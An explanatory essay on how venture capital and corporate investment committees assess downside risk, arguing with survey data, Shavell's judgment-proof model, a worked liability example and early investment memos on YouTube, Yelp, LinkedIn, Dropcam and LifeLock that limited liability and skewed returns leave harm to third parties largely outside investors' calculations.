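# How venture and corporate investment committees assess the downside risk of new technology

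## Who decides on an investment, and what counts as downside

An investment committee is the group of partners or executives who approve or reject an investment. In a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young private companies, the committee is usually the partners themselves. In a large company that backs start-ups, it is usually a panel of senior executives. The committee works from an investment memo, which sets out the case for the deal and its risks, and from colleagues' checks on the company. It looks mainly for risks to the investor's money. A new technology can also harm its users and people who don't use it, and how much weight a committee gives these harms depends a good deal on whose money it is investing and how soon that money must be returned.

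### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership. Its limited partners are pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, who supply nearly all the money and have no vote on individual deals. Its general partners run the fund, find the companies, negotiate the price and sit on the boards. By convention, they receive a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and a 20% share of the profits, called carried interest. They receive the fee regardless of results, but they earn carried interest only if the fund sells its holdings for more than it paid.

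A fund usually lasts about ten years. The general partners make new investments in the early years, then spend the rest helping the companies grow and exiting them. Shares in a private company have no ready market, so an exit means listing the company on a stock exchange or selling it to a bigger one. The deadline has become less strict lately because investors can now also sell a stake to another investor while the company stays private. According to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), a legal guide, such sales reached a record of about $226 billion in 2025. Funds are still under pressure to return cash, though. New commitments from limited partners fell from $219 billion in 2024 to $118 billion in 2025, after years in which older funds had paid out little.

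Most of what outsiders know about how general partners work comes from *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016 and later interviewed 29 in more depth. The firms were small, averaging 14 employees, five of them senior. The median fund held $120 million. About 84% of firms planned to raise another fund, for which they would need to show limited partners good results from the last one. According to Gornall's summary of the survey, most respondents believed that limited partners care mainly about absolute returns, meaning cash back per dollar invested and the annual rate of return after fees.

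The sample leans towards successful firms, because the professors recruited heavily among graduates of their own business schools and failed investors seldom respond to surveys. It also includes 38 of the 50 most active firms, so it represents the part of the industry that invests most of the money.

### From first contact to closing

Partners see far more companies than they can fund. Gompers and colleagues asked how many companies reach each step for every deal that closes, and the averages differ by sector:

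| Step | All firms | Information technology investors | Healthcare investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the firm considers the company | 101 | 151 | 78 |
| The firm meets the management | 28 | 50 | 20 |
| The partners review it together | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Formal due diligence | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Term sheet | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Closing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A deal starts with one member of the firm, who most often hears of the company through professional contacts (31% of deals) or goes looking for it (28%). Founders approach the firm unasked in only one deal in ten. If the meeting with management goes well, that member presents the company to the other partners. If they like it, the firm begins due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. It calls references, talks to customers and outside experts, and builds a financial model. Then it offers a term sheet, a short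 and mostly non-binding statement of the amount, the price and the rights that the investor wants. More checking follows, lawyers draft the contracts, and the deal closes. Some firms offer a term sheet before any formal diligence to secure a company that others also want.

Roughly 95 of every 100 companies drop out before formal due diligence starts. If investors check for harm to outsiders during due diligence, they therefore check only about five of those companies. An earlier check has to fit into a first reading of the founders' pitch.

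The later steps leave little spare time either. The average deal takes 83 days, 118 hours of due diligence and ten reference calls. Investors who specialise in information technology, which includes software and consumer internet companies, spend 76 hours on due diligence. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, list the topics covered: the management team, the product and technology, the size of the market, competitors, the business model, the valuation, legal status "and other topics". Of the topics named, legal status comes closest to covering harm, but it includes only harm that the law addresses.

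Fu and Taylor also measured what makes investors do less diligence. They used phone location signals around office buildings to estimate how long investors and start-up staff met in person before some 22,000 US deals between 2018 and 2023. Diligence hours were 13% lower when twice as many rival investors were meeting the start-up, and 22% lower when an investor had twice as many recent deals per employee. The measure misses calls and video meetings, but the pattern fits the incentives, since a slow investor can lose a contested deal. Less diligence went with more very good and very bad results, which a diversified investor can tolerate, and in most of their tests it made no significant difference to the average return. A further check on harm to third parties would add hours to the deals where investors are already cutting them.

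At the end the partners vote. About half the firms in the survey by Gompers and colleagues require unanimity, and another 7% allow one dissenter. Roughly 20% work by consensus with a veto for some partners, and 15% decide by majority. In most firms, then, one or two people can stop a deal for any reason, so a single partner worried about societal harm would have real power.

Software now does much of the early sorting. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people at firms that make heavy use of AI. One firm's system goes through about a thousand companies a week and forwards a few dozen. People still make the final decision, partly because limited partners require a human to sign off, but the software's criteria determine which companies the firm's partners see.

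### What the partners look for

When firms were asked what matters in choosing a company, 95% named the management team, 83% the business model, 74% the product and 68% the market. When asked for the single most important factor, 47% named the team, 14% fit with the fund, 13% the product, 10% the business model and 8% the market. Healthcare investors ranked the product slightly above the team, presumably because a patent or molecule remains if the managers leave.

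Investors can flatter themselves in self-reports like these, but records of actual decisions show similar criteria. In *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) studied one early-stage firm's due diligence data on more than 8,000 companies, which the firm had rated on team, market, product and exit prospects. They found that team ratings predicted which companies got initial funding, while market and product ratings better explained which did well later, so investors may give the team too much weight even on commercial grounds. Designers of AI screening tools have adopted much the same criteria. *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that sorts incoming deals, gives founders the most weight, followed by market, finances, customer demand and the company's vision. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which uses several cooperating AI programs to evaluate start-ups, begins with four questions about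 the company, its team, its product and its market. Neither system has a separate criterion for people the product might injure.

Of the surveyed firms that set a required return, 64% vary it with the riskiness of the investment. The average firm that uses a multiple requires 5.5 times its money back, while late-stage investors require 3.2 times. These high multiples make sense given the firms' past deals, of which 24% lost money and 9% returned more than ten times the stake. Yet 9% of firms use no financial metric, and 44% say they often invest on gut feeling.

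The questionnaire given to these investors, which Gompers and colleagues published in full as an online appendix, contains no question about harm to others. Its list of factors for choosing a company runs from the size of the market to the investor's "ability to add value". Its list of reasons for failure includes bad luck, bad timing and quarrels on the board, but no lawsuit, regulator or public scandal. Respondents could write something under "Other", but the published ranking of factors shows no answer about harm to others. This omission is weak evidence about what investors think in private. It is somewhat better evidence about what the trade treats as normal, because the professors tested drafts on a dozen venture capitalists before sending out the final version.

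In June and July 2020, the same team sent a shorter questionnaire to 1,033 venture capitalists at 915 firms, this time including corporate investors, for *Venture Capitalists and COVID-19* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020). They asked how the pandemic had affected the portfolio (10% of companies were in serious trouble) and how it would affect returns, which respondents expected to fall by 1.6 percentage points a year. Investors were not asked how portfolio companies might affect the world until a much smaller survey about AI in 2025–26.

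### When a company does the investing

Large companies also buy stakes in start-ups, often through a corporate venture arm, an in-house team that works somewhat like a venture firm. The value of deals with corporate venture investors rose by 41% in 2025, according to Chambers. These arms have different aims from venture funds. *Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev, 2022) reports interviews with the venture arms of 74 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Half named developing new businesses as a main objective, 37% named supporting existing ones, and only 25% named financial returns. A start-up whose shares do poorly may still be a success for such an investor if its technology ends up in the parent company's products.

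A corporate venture team first agrees on a deal under its own rules, and then a committee votes on it. In 93% of the companies covered by Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Peek Inside the Hidden, Messy World of Corporate Venture Capital* (2022), that committee consists of the parent company's executives, and their vote often has to be nearly unanimous. These executives may run finance, research or strategy, and each has a different idea of what the investment is for. More than 60% of the venture staff said that their parent company does not understand how venture capital works.

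Most corporate venture arms invest from the parent company's balance sheet rather than from a fund committed by limited partners, according to *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital*. They therefore have no ten-year fund deadline, but they are vulnerable to budget changes and new chief executives. One finance chief told the venture team that he would treat every investment as a research expense from the day it closed. Corporate investors said they were judged over short periods, while ordinary venture capitalists get a decade or longer. A third of active corporate venture arms had shut or gone dormant within three years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*.

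A corporate committee also has its parent company's reputation to protect. If a product injured someone, few people could name the venture funds behind it, but news reports would include a famous parent's name, and its existing customers would see them. In principle, that gives the committee's executives a reason, which a small partnership lacks, to consider harm. It is unclear whether they act on it. Fu and Taylor found that corporate venture investors spend less time than traditional venture firms meeting with start-ups before investing, and the 2020 survey found only modest differences between the two groups' practices. The parent may also want the technology enough to accept the risk.

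### The investor's loss and everyone else's

"Downside" can mean two things, which are often confused. Investors use "downside risk" to mean the chance and size of their own loss on a deal. Societal harm is damage to users or third parties, whether or not the investor loses money. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants. If no employer buys it, the fund can lose the whole $5 million, but hardly anyone outside the company is worse off. If it sells well and wrongly rejects thousands of qualified people, the fund may make ten times its money. The committee would count only the first outcome as downside, because its numbers leave out the rejected applicants' losses.

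They can get there by four routes:

- **Lawsuits.** Injured people sue, and the damages and legal fees come out of the company's cash. A pending case can also scare off a buyer just when the fund needs an exit. But the victims have to know that they were harmed, show that this product did it, and find a law that covers the injury.
- **Regulation.** An authority can fine the company, order it to change the product or ban it. In AI deals, Chambers reports, diligence has already shifted towards regulation, data governance and national security. Rules tend to arrive after a technology has spread, which can be after the early investors have sold.
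- **Lost customers.** Buyers leave when they learn of the harm, provided they mind. The screening software's customers are employers, and the people it hurts are applicants, who have no contract to cancel.
- **Lost staff.** Engineers resign or turn down offers. For investors who rank the team above everything else this ought to be alarming, though employees who hold shares have their own reasons to stay.

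Some investors already believe the two kinds of downside are linked. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of the venture investors it surveyed on responsible AI think companies with stronger data and AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, as do 83% of those with more than five years' experience. However, the survey had only 56 respondents and was run by organisations that promote responsible investment, so its results may not represent the industry. It also measured beliefs about returns, which give a committee reason to care about a harm only where one of the four routes is open.

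A fund may not bear the loss from a technology's harm if it sells its shares before the harm surfaces. For example, if the fund sells in year eight and the harm surfaces in year twelve, the fund keeps its profit, and the loss falls on whoever owns the company by then and on the people harmed.

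## How the arithmetic of a deal treats harm to society

An investor works out what a deal is worth by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A venture fund can lose only what it put in, while its best deals return hundreds of times that amount. Harm to other people therefore barely changes the total, even when the law makes the company pay for it.

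### Most deals lose money and a few pay for the rest

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) tracked US start-ups that raised their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on about 55% of them, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the proceeds. Many of the sale prices are estimates, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

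Later figures make the typical deal look worse. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times the investment or more. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, by the PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford (2025), estimates that about 80% of investments return no more than the money invested and fewer than 5% return twenty times or more. The figure of 24% from Gompers and colleagues is much lower, but their survey leaned towards successful firms. The datasets also count different things (companies in one, funding rounds in another), so the exact share of losers is uncertain, but returns are skewed in all of them.

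It is strongest at the start of a company's life. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, calculated how many times their money investors got back, by funding round:

| Round | Median deal | Best 10% start at | Best 1% start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (the earliest) | 0.00 | 3.25 | 124.58 |
| Series A | 0.00 | 8.80 | 77.65 |
| Series B | 0.26 | 6.56 | 36.10 |
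| Series C and later | 0.30 | 4.01 | 19.76 |

In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 the stake was worth over $4 billion, more than 320 times as much. If Sequoia had put the same sum into each of nineteen other companies and all of them had become worthless, it would have lost less than $240 million. A partner at Bessemer, another venture firm, had declined to meet Google's founders. Bessemer now publishes a list of successful companies it turned down.

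Partners can't avoid this by choosing more carefully, because they are poor at telling winners from losers. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large and successful firm gave each company when they first invested, and found a correlation of only 0.1 between those scores and eventual returns. A committee that rejects every company with an obvious flaw will therefore reject some of the few whose returns would have paid for the fund.

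*Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 55 of the largest venture firms, of which 35 replied. For seed deals, 60% let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% let one partner go ahead unless a colleague vetoes the deal. For later-stage companies, the same firms mostly want a majority or unanimity. They say they use the one-partner rule to catch outliers. An outstanding company tends to be outstanding in one respect and ordinary or flawed in the others, so most partners will see little in it. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the fund had a 56% chance of at least one tenfold return if a single vote was enough, 20% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. The example assumes that partners' judgments are independent of one another, which exaggerates the gap.

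Under this rule, a partner who fears that a product will hurt people often can't stop a seed deal, but could at the many smaller firms that require unanimity. The appendix to the 2020 draft deals with the reverse case, investments with a small chance of an enormous loss. Unanimity is then the safest rule, because one partner who sees the disaster coming can prevent it. A technology that might injure millions of people is that kind of investment for society, but not for the fund, which can lose only its stake.

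Failures still matter to a fund. CFA Institute (2026) argues that cutting them by a tenth meaningfully raises a venture portfolio's return, which is a reason to avoid companies that a lawsuit or a ban would destroy. But the fund benefits equally from avoiding a company that would have failed because it hurt people and one that would have failed because it ran out of customers.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

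Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company owes more than it owns, they lose the value of their shares but do not owe the rest. People the company has injured can collect only what it has, plus any insurance.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how parties behave when they are judgment proof, meaning they can't pay the full amount for which a court holds them liable. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility weighs it as a $100 million loss.

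Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given those precautions, *h* the harm, and *y* the injurer's assets. Society's expected cost is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of precaution minimizes it. The injurer's expected cost is only *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of *y* and *h*. If *y* is below *h*, a dollar spent on precautions saves the injurer less than it saves society, so he spends too little. He will also take up some dangerous activities that he would have avoided if he had to pay for all the harm. If his assets are low enough, he takes no care at all. The problem is milder where the law holds people liable only for negligence, because reasonable care then removes their liability, which gives them more reason to take it.

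Young technology companies fit this description well. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to start-ups that sell legal help from AI. Many have little money, and their terms of service often limit what they owe a customer. Their customers came to them because they couldn't afford a lawyer, so they can hardly afford to hire one to sue the company. Such companies also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses he would otherwise never have to bear.

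### A worked example

A fund pays $10 million for 10% of a start-up. The company has a 5% chance of being worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $250 million, so the fund's stake is worth $25 million, two and a half times the price.

Suppose that the company, if it succeeds, has a 20% chance of causing $30 billion in damage to other people. The chance that it both succeeds and causes the damage is 1%, so the expected damage is $300 million, more than the company's expected value to all its shareholders combined. Anyone who had to pay for the damage as well as receive the profits would turn the deal down.

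If every victim sues and wins, the company pays out its $5 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims recover a sixth of their losses. The shareholders get nothing in that case and keep the whole $5 billion in the other 80% of successes. The fund's stake is therefore worth 10% × 5% × 80% × $5 billion, or $20 million, and the fund still expects to double its money.

If *q* is the chance that success brings ruinous harm, the stake is worth $25 million × (1 − *q*). That equals the $10 million price when *q* is 60%, which makes the expected damage $900 million. If the fund had to bear its 10% share of all the damage, the deal would stop being worthwhile when *q* reached 10%. With limited liability, a fund that requires an expected doubling of its money would accept a *q* of up to 20%, the same limit it would set on the chance of a rival destroying the company. The stake's value doesn't depend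 on how far the damage exceeds the company's value, so when *q* is 20%, the stake is worth $20 million even if the damage is $300 billion. Human extinction, which Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) turned into a mock risk factor for AI companies' share listings, would not lower the stake's value any further.

The same arithmetic discourages spending on safety. Suppose the company has succeeded and could cut the chance of harm from 20% to 10% by spending $1 billion. That would prevent $3 billion of expected damage to other people but add only $500 million to the expected value of the shares, so shareholders would vote it down.

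### Early sale, users' benefits and compulsory insurance

If the fund sells its shares before the harm appears, the result depends on what the buyers know. Buyers who don't know of the danger pay the full $5 billion for a successful company, and the stake is worth $25 million again. The fund would then have no reason to refuse the deal, however likely the harm. Well-informed buyers would pay $4 billion, because they too would lose everything in one case out of five. The stake would then be worth $20 million again, but no less, because the buyers also have limited liability.

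Counting users' benefits can reverse the conclusion about the deal. A company's value measures what its owners can collect, but people usually get more from a useful product than they pay for it. In the example, if success brought users more than $1.2 billion of benefit beyond the price, a modest amount for a $5 billion company, the expected gains would exceed the expected damage even at a 20% chance of harm. A committee that rejected every deal whose expected harm exceeded the company's expected value would therefore turn away some technologies that do more good than harm. However, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, and nothing in the deal compensates those who are harmed.

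Compulsory insurance changes the fund's own calculation the most. If the chance of harm is 20%, a fair premium for $30 billion of cover is $6 billion, which is more than the company's $5 billion value. The company could never launch, so the fund would refuse to invest. On these terms it would invest only if the chance of harm were below 10%, or up to 16% if it could negotiate a larger share. Precautions would now be worth paying for, because cutting the chance of harm from 20% to 5% would reduce the company's premium to $1.5 billion.

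| Terms of the example, with a 20% chance of harm | Value of the fund's stake | Fund refuses when the chance of harm passes |
|---|---|---|
| Company never has to pay | $25m | no limit |
| Full liability, fund holds its shares | $20m | 60% |
| Fund sells first, buyers unaware | $25m | no limit |
| Fund sells first, buyers well informed | $20m | 60% |
| Compulsory insurance for $10bn | $12m | 24% |
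| Compulsory insurance for all $30bn | nothing | 10% |

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes drawbacks of requiring full cover. Some people can't pay the premium even though their activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement may be for less than the full damage. In the example, the $6 billion premium would stop the launch even if users would gain $20 billion. Insurance also improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the insured party is and adjust the premium to match. Otherwise, insurance leaves that party with less to lose from an accident. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer takes no care if fully covered by an insurer that can't observe it.

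It is hard to tell how careful the companies that build the most capable AI models are. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, nevertheless argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that requiring these companies to insure could reduce harm if the requirement were narrow. It would cover catastrophes but not routine claims, and would push a few large developers towards one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes the nuclear industry as its model. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable for defined catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. Their liability would be capped, but the cap would be well above what they could pay themselves, and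 so higher than the limit that bankruptcy already sets on what they pay.

### How a corporate committee does the sum

Finance chiefs of large companies generally value a project by discounting its cash flows. They forecast its earnings and costs for each year, reduce each figure by a yearly rate to allow for delay and risk, and add up the results. They then subtract the initial outlay to get the net present value, and a positive figure favours the project. Many companies also set a hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return they will accept. Gompers and colleagues found that few venture capitalists work this way. Venture capitalists most often use the multiple of money returned, and 31% of early-stage investors don't forecast cash flows at all.

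A forecast of yearly costs can include a future damages bill, but discounting shrinks it quickly. A $30 billion payment due in fifteen years has a present value of about $19 billion at a discount rate of 3%, $5.5 billion at 12% and $1 billion at 25%. Committees raise the rate for risky projects, which is sensible for uncertain income. If they use the same high rate for uncertain costs, they discount possible harm most heavily for the riskiest technologies.

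The corporate tool best suited to an untried technology is the real option, the right to learn more before deciding whether to invest the rest of the money. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 on average after costs, so the experiment is worth up to $89. Many companies apply this idea by funding research in stages, and at each approval gate the committee reviews the latest results before releasing more money. Venture funds do much the same by investing in successive rounds.

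A gate could also stop a dangerous product, if somebody pays for the test. Once the start-up in the earlier example has succeeded, it is worth $5 billion. A perfect test would show whether its product will do the $30 billion of damage, but it would be worth nothing to the shareholders. If the product is dangerous, they end up with nothing either way, because the company withdraws the product after the test or the harm bankrupts it. If they hope to sell their shares first, they would rather not know. A large company that owned the product outright and could pay the $30 billion would value the test. Without it, the company would expect to lose $1 billion by launching, so it would shelve the product. With it, the company could launch in the 80% of cases that are safe, for an expected gain of $4 billion, and it would pay up to that much for the test.

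That result depends on the large company owning the product. If it buys 10% of the start-up instead, limited liability protects it as it protects a fund, and the 60% threshold applies again. Harm counts in its calculation again, because it has more assets to lose, if it sells the technology under its own name, promises by contract to cover the start-up's liabilities, or faces a court that disregards the legal separation between the two companies. Shavell thought that making a second party liable reduces risk to the degree that this party has its own assets at stake and can control the injurer. A minority investor usually has the assets but not the control. A parent company with full control can keep a dangerous business in a separate company to protect its own assets.

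An AI developer can also grow large enough to pay for serious harm it causes. Four US venture deals totaled $77.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Stanford. A developer valued in the hundreds of billions could probably pay for $30 billion of damage, so its shareholders have good reason to care about harm on that scale. Damage in the trillions would still exceed the most they could lose.

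### Whether share prices already include the harm

Investors can reply that regulators and customers often punish a company long before a lawsuit ends, and that buyers at a stock market listing will ask about both risks. If share prices already reflect these risks, a fund that wants a good exit has to consider them, even with limited liability.

Research on public companies partly supports this reply. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, reviews earlier studies which found that investors demand higher returns, and so pay lower prices, for alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares and for companies exposed to cyberattacks. Shen identified four kinds of AI risk news in 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then tested whether shares that move with each kind of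 news earn different returns.

Only the misinformation measure gave a reliable result. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for the usual risk factors. But the peaks in that measure came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen concludes that investors want compensation for uncertainty about regulation, which suggests that regulation affects share prices. The other three measures showed no dependable effect. Investors may still take those harms into account, because a danger specific to one company can lower its share price without raising returns across the market, since shareholders can protect themselves by owning many companies.

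An event study looks more closely at individual companies. It compares a share's price movement in the days around a piece of news with the movement expected without it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did this for technology-service firms around AI announcements in early 2026. After an announcement on February 24, prices fell most for the firms whose revenue was most threatened by AI that can modernise old software. Trading volume also jumped, though almost as much in the comparison group, and the paper calls the exercise exploratory. Markets can evidently react within days to news about AI, but this news threatened the firms' own income, so the study doesn't show how investors respond when a firm's product harms others.

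How much a harm counts in the arithmetic of a deal probably depends heavily on who gets hurt. Trout argues that markets discipline companies fairly well for accidents that injure their own customers, who can buy elsewhere, but much less for catastrophes that harm outsiders. An AI accident on the scale of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would also make the public distrust every developer, so the one responsible would bear only part of the reputational damage.

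Regulation can prevent harm even if it doesn't change the fund's calculation. If a regulator tested the start-up's product and banned it in the 20% of cases where it was dangerous, the shareholders would lose everything in the same cases where a lawsuit would have bankrupted the company. The stake would still be worth $20 million and the fund would still invest, but the ban would prevent the $300 million of expected damage.

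## What investors wrote about the risks of internet and social media companies

Venture firms rarely publish their investment memos. Sequoia's memo on YouTube became public through a copyright lawsuit. Bessemer Venture Partners has published memos on twelve of its investments, and the software company Cadence lists those memos on its blog. Eight of these thirteen memos cover consumer internet companies and have a section on risk. In them, partners worried at length about rivals, revenue and hiring. Only one, about a company that sold protection against identity theft, has a section on the law.

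### YouTube and copyright

Roelof Botha, a partner at Sequoia, dated his memo on YouTube Friday, September 2, 2005, and wanted to give the founders an answer on Monday. A Letter Day's *Letters #125/126* reprints the memo with a commentary by another investor, Miles Grimshaw. YouTube, which had launched in June, held 15,000 videos and served 100,000 a day. Botha proposed investing $1 million immediately and $4 million once the company met certain milestones, for about 30% of the shares.

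His five key risks fill half of the memo's three pages: larger companies might compete, advertising revenue was unknown, the cost of serving video might not stay low as volume grew, the supply of videos might not keep pace with the audience, and few comparable companies had sold for a high price. Copyright is not on the list. The founders mentioned it only as a point about competition, in the supporting material, where they admitted that two rival sites might do better than YouTube at viral videos "due to copyrights and obscene content".

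The same document contained a sign of the copyright risk. To show demand, the founders cited clips that had drawn more viewers online than on television, including Janet Jackson's Super Bowl halftime show. MTV, owned by the media company Viacom, had produced that show, and in March 2007 Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. Botha's milestones for the second payment were a business plan, an advertising product, five advertisers, capacity for a million views a day and a head of business development, and none of them covered what users could upload.

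Botha may have thought the law protected YouTube. The "safe harbor" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 limits a website's liability for infringing material that its users store there. The scope of the safe harbor was unclear enough that an appeals court judge, Cabranes (2012), was still working it out in the Viacom case seven years after the memo. According to the law firm Fenwick (2012), the court set aside YouTube's earlier victory but largely agreed with the lower court on how the safe harbor works. YouTube won again in 2013, and the two sides settled in 2014.

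In March 2006, soon after the investment, Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, wrote a report warning that clips of *South Park*, *The Daily Show* and other well-known programmes were still on the site, and recommended removing "blatantly illegal" content. According to Viacom's court filings, the report went to the board, where Botha had a seat. Viacom, which was suing YouTube, later argued that the company knew infringement was highly probable and chose not to look.

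The legal risk that Botha left out of his memo was real, but it ended well for the fund. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*, which he hosts, Botha recalls lawsuits that "threatened to kill the business". According to Sequoia's summary, legal pressure forced YouTube's sale to Google, which came thirteen months after the memo. Grimshaw estimates that Sequoia made about $480 million on less than $10 million, assuming it kept its 30% share. Google then spent years fighting the case.

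### Counting the risks

Bessemer's seven memos with risk sections cover the review site Yelp, the identity-protection service LifeLock, the professional network LinkedIn, the home camera Dropcam, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, the image-sharing site Pinterest and the game-streaming site Twitch. In the table, market risks concern customers, revenue, rivals and sale prices, and execution risks concern the team and its ability to build and run the product.

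| Company | Date of memo | Market | Execution | Legal | Harm to users or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | September 2005 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Yelp | October 2005 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LifeLock | September 2006 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| LinkedIn | December 2006 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropcam | January 2009 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fiverr | January 2011 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinterest | April 2011 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
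| Twitch | July 2012 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Another reader might move a risk or two between the market and execution columns, but the legal and harm columns would hardly change. The only entry under harm is a possible data breach at LifeLock, and the partners who listed it were worried about its effect on the company.

None of the eight memos list harassment, misinformation or effects on children as a risk, although LifeLock's price list has a rate for minors. Copyright comes up a second time, again as a business matter, in *Twitch*, where Cowan, Kurzweil and colleagues (2012) described a marketplace in which gamers use the publishers' intellectual property as "raw materials". They checked that the large publishers welcomed this, and listed the risk that publishers could be fickle or start rival sites.

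### Harms that the memos describe as features

Several memos include facts that suggested a possible harm, but the partners discussed them as matters of revenue or product. Bessemer Venture Partners' *LinkedIn* recommended paying $12.5 million for 5% of a company with eight million members. LinkedIn had sold aggregate data about those members to a hedge fund. If many employees of one company suddenly joined or updated their profiles, the fund took it as a sign of coming layoffs and a reason to bet against the shares. The sales made up 6% of LinkedIn's 2006 revenue, and the results later disappointed. The memo presents the episode as evidence of the team's creativity and does not discuss whether members would have agreed to it. It puts the chance of losing capital at under 1%.

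Yelp was selling advertising to local merchants who often had not asked to be on the site. Bessemer Venture Partners' memo *Yelp* describes a "carrot", better placement for merchants who paid, and a "stick", links to competitors on the pages of those who didn't. About a third of the advertisers had signed up after phoning to ask how to get the links removed, which the memo presents as a promising sign about sales. The only risk it attaches to the scheme is that too few merchants might pay.

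The Los Angeles Times' *Logic behind Yelp's about-face* recounts that in February 2009 a weekly newspaper published accusations that Yelp's salespeople offered to hide bad reviews for businesses that advertised. Yelp denied it, and in 2014 a federal appeals court rejected merchants' claims of extortion. Still, an investor who had considered how the "stick" felt to a restaurant owner would have foreseen this kind of dispute.

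The omission of privacy from the Dropcam memo is harder to explain as an oversight, because a camera that sends video from people's homes to a company's servers raises an obvious privacy question. *Dropcam* (Cowan, Cham and Kurzweil, 2009) reports that the founders hoped to recognise faces and email customers a picture of everyone who had come to the front door. They also planned a public website for the more interesting streams. The five risks in the memo concern video quality, set-up, customer support, marketing and the founders' inexperience. Perhaps nobody thought privacy was urgent, because the investment was $200,000 and, according to the memo, the founders didn't put much stock in their more distant plans.

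In Xconomy's *Eye on the Living Room* (2013), Dropcam founder Greg Duffy said that customers paid for the camera and storage, so the company, unlike Facebook, had no incentive to use their video for anything else. A year later Google-owned Nest bought Dropcam for $555 million and promised not to share customers' data with Google without permission. The sale gave the investors their exit, and customers then had to rely more on that promise than on Dropcam's business model to protect their privacy.

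The memos also treat the time people spend on a site only as a strength. Bessemer thought LinkedIn's weakness was that few members "live on the site" as students did on Facebook. Twitch's backers cited as a strength that its daily visitors watched for more than 75 minutes. Since 2022, US families and school districts have sued social media companies over designs that they say keep children hooked, a complaint about something close to what the investors hoped would increase.

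### LifeLock, where a committee did study the law

For $10 a month, LifeLock asked credit agencies to put a fraud alert on a customer's file and renewed it every 90 days. It also promised to spend up to $1 million to help a customer whose identity was stolen. In *LifeLock*, Cowan, Cham and Neider (2006) had serious worries about regulators and about one founder, whom the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had barred from the credit improvement business. Bessemer hired investigators and a former FTC commissioner.

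Bessemer's memo on LifeLock describes three regulatory risks. State agencies might treat the company's $1 million guarantee as insurance, which requires a licence. Congress might make fraud alerts harder to request. The FTC might find LifeLock's promises deceptive. A former FTC commissioner at first thought the promises were overblown, then judged them legitimate with a few modifications. Bessemer said it would ask LifeLock to make the changes and no longer considered this a major risk. The partners also mentioned a possible legal claim by a former business partner, and negotiated protection against undisclosed liabilities.

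This was far more thorough than anything in the other seven memos, but LifeLock still ran into legal trouble. In March 2010 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges by the FTC and 35 states that it had made false claims about its service and its data security. In 2015 it agreed to pay another $100 million over charges that it had violated the 2010 settlement. By then, a federal judge had also ruled, in a case brought by the credit agency Experian, that companies like LifeLock could not place fraud alerts on consumers' behalf.

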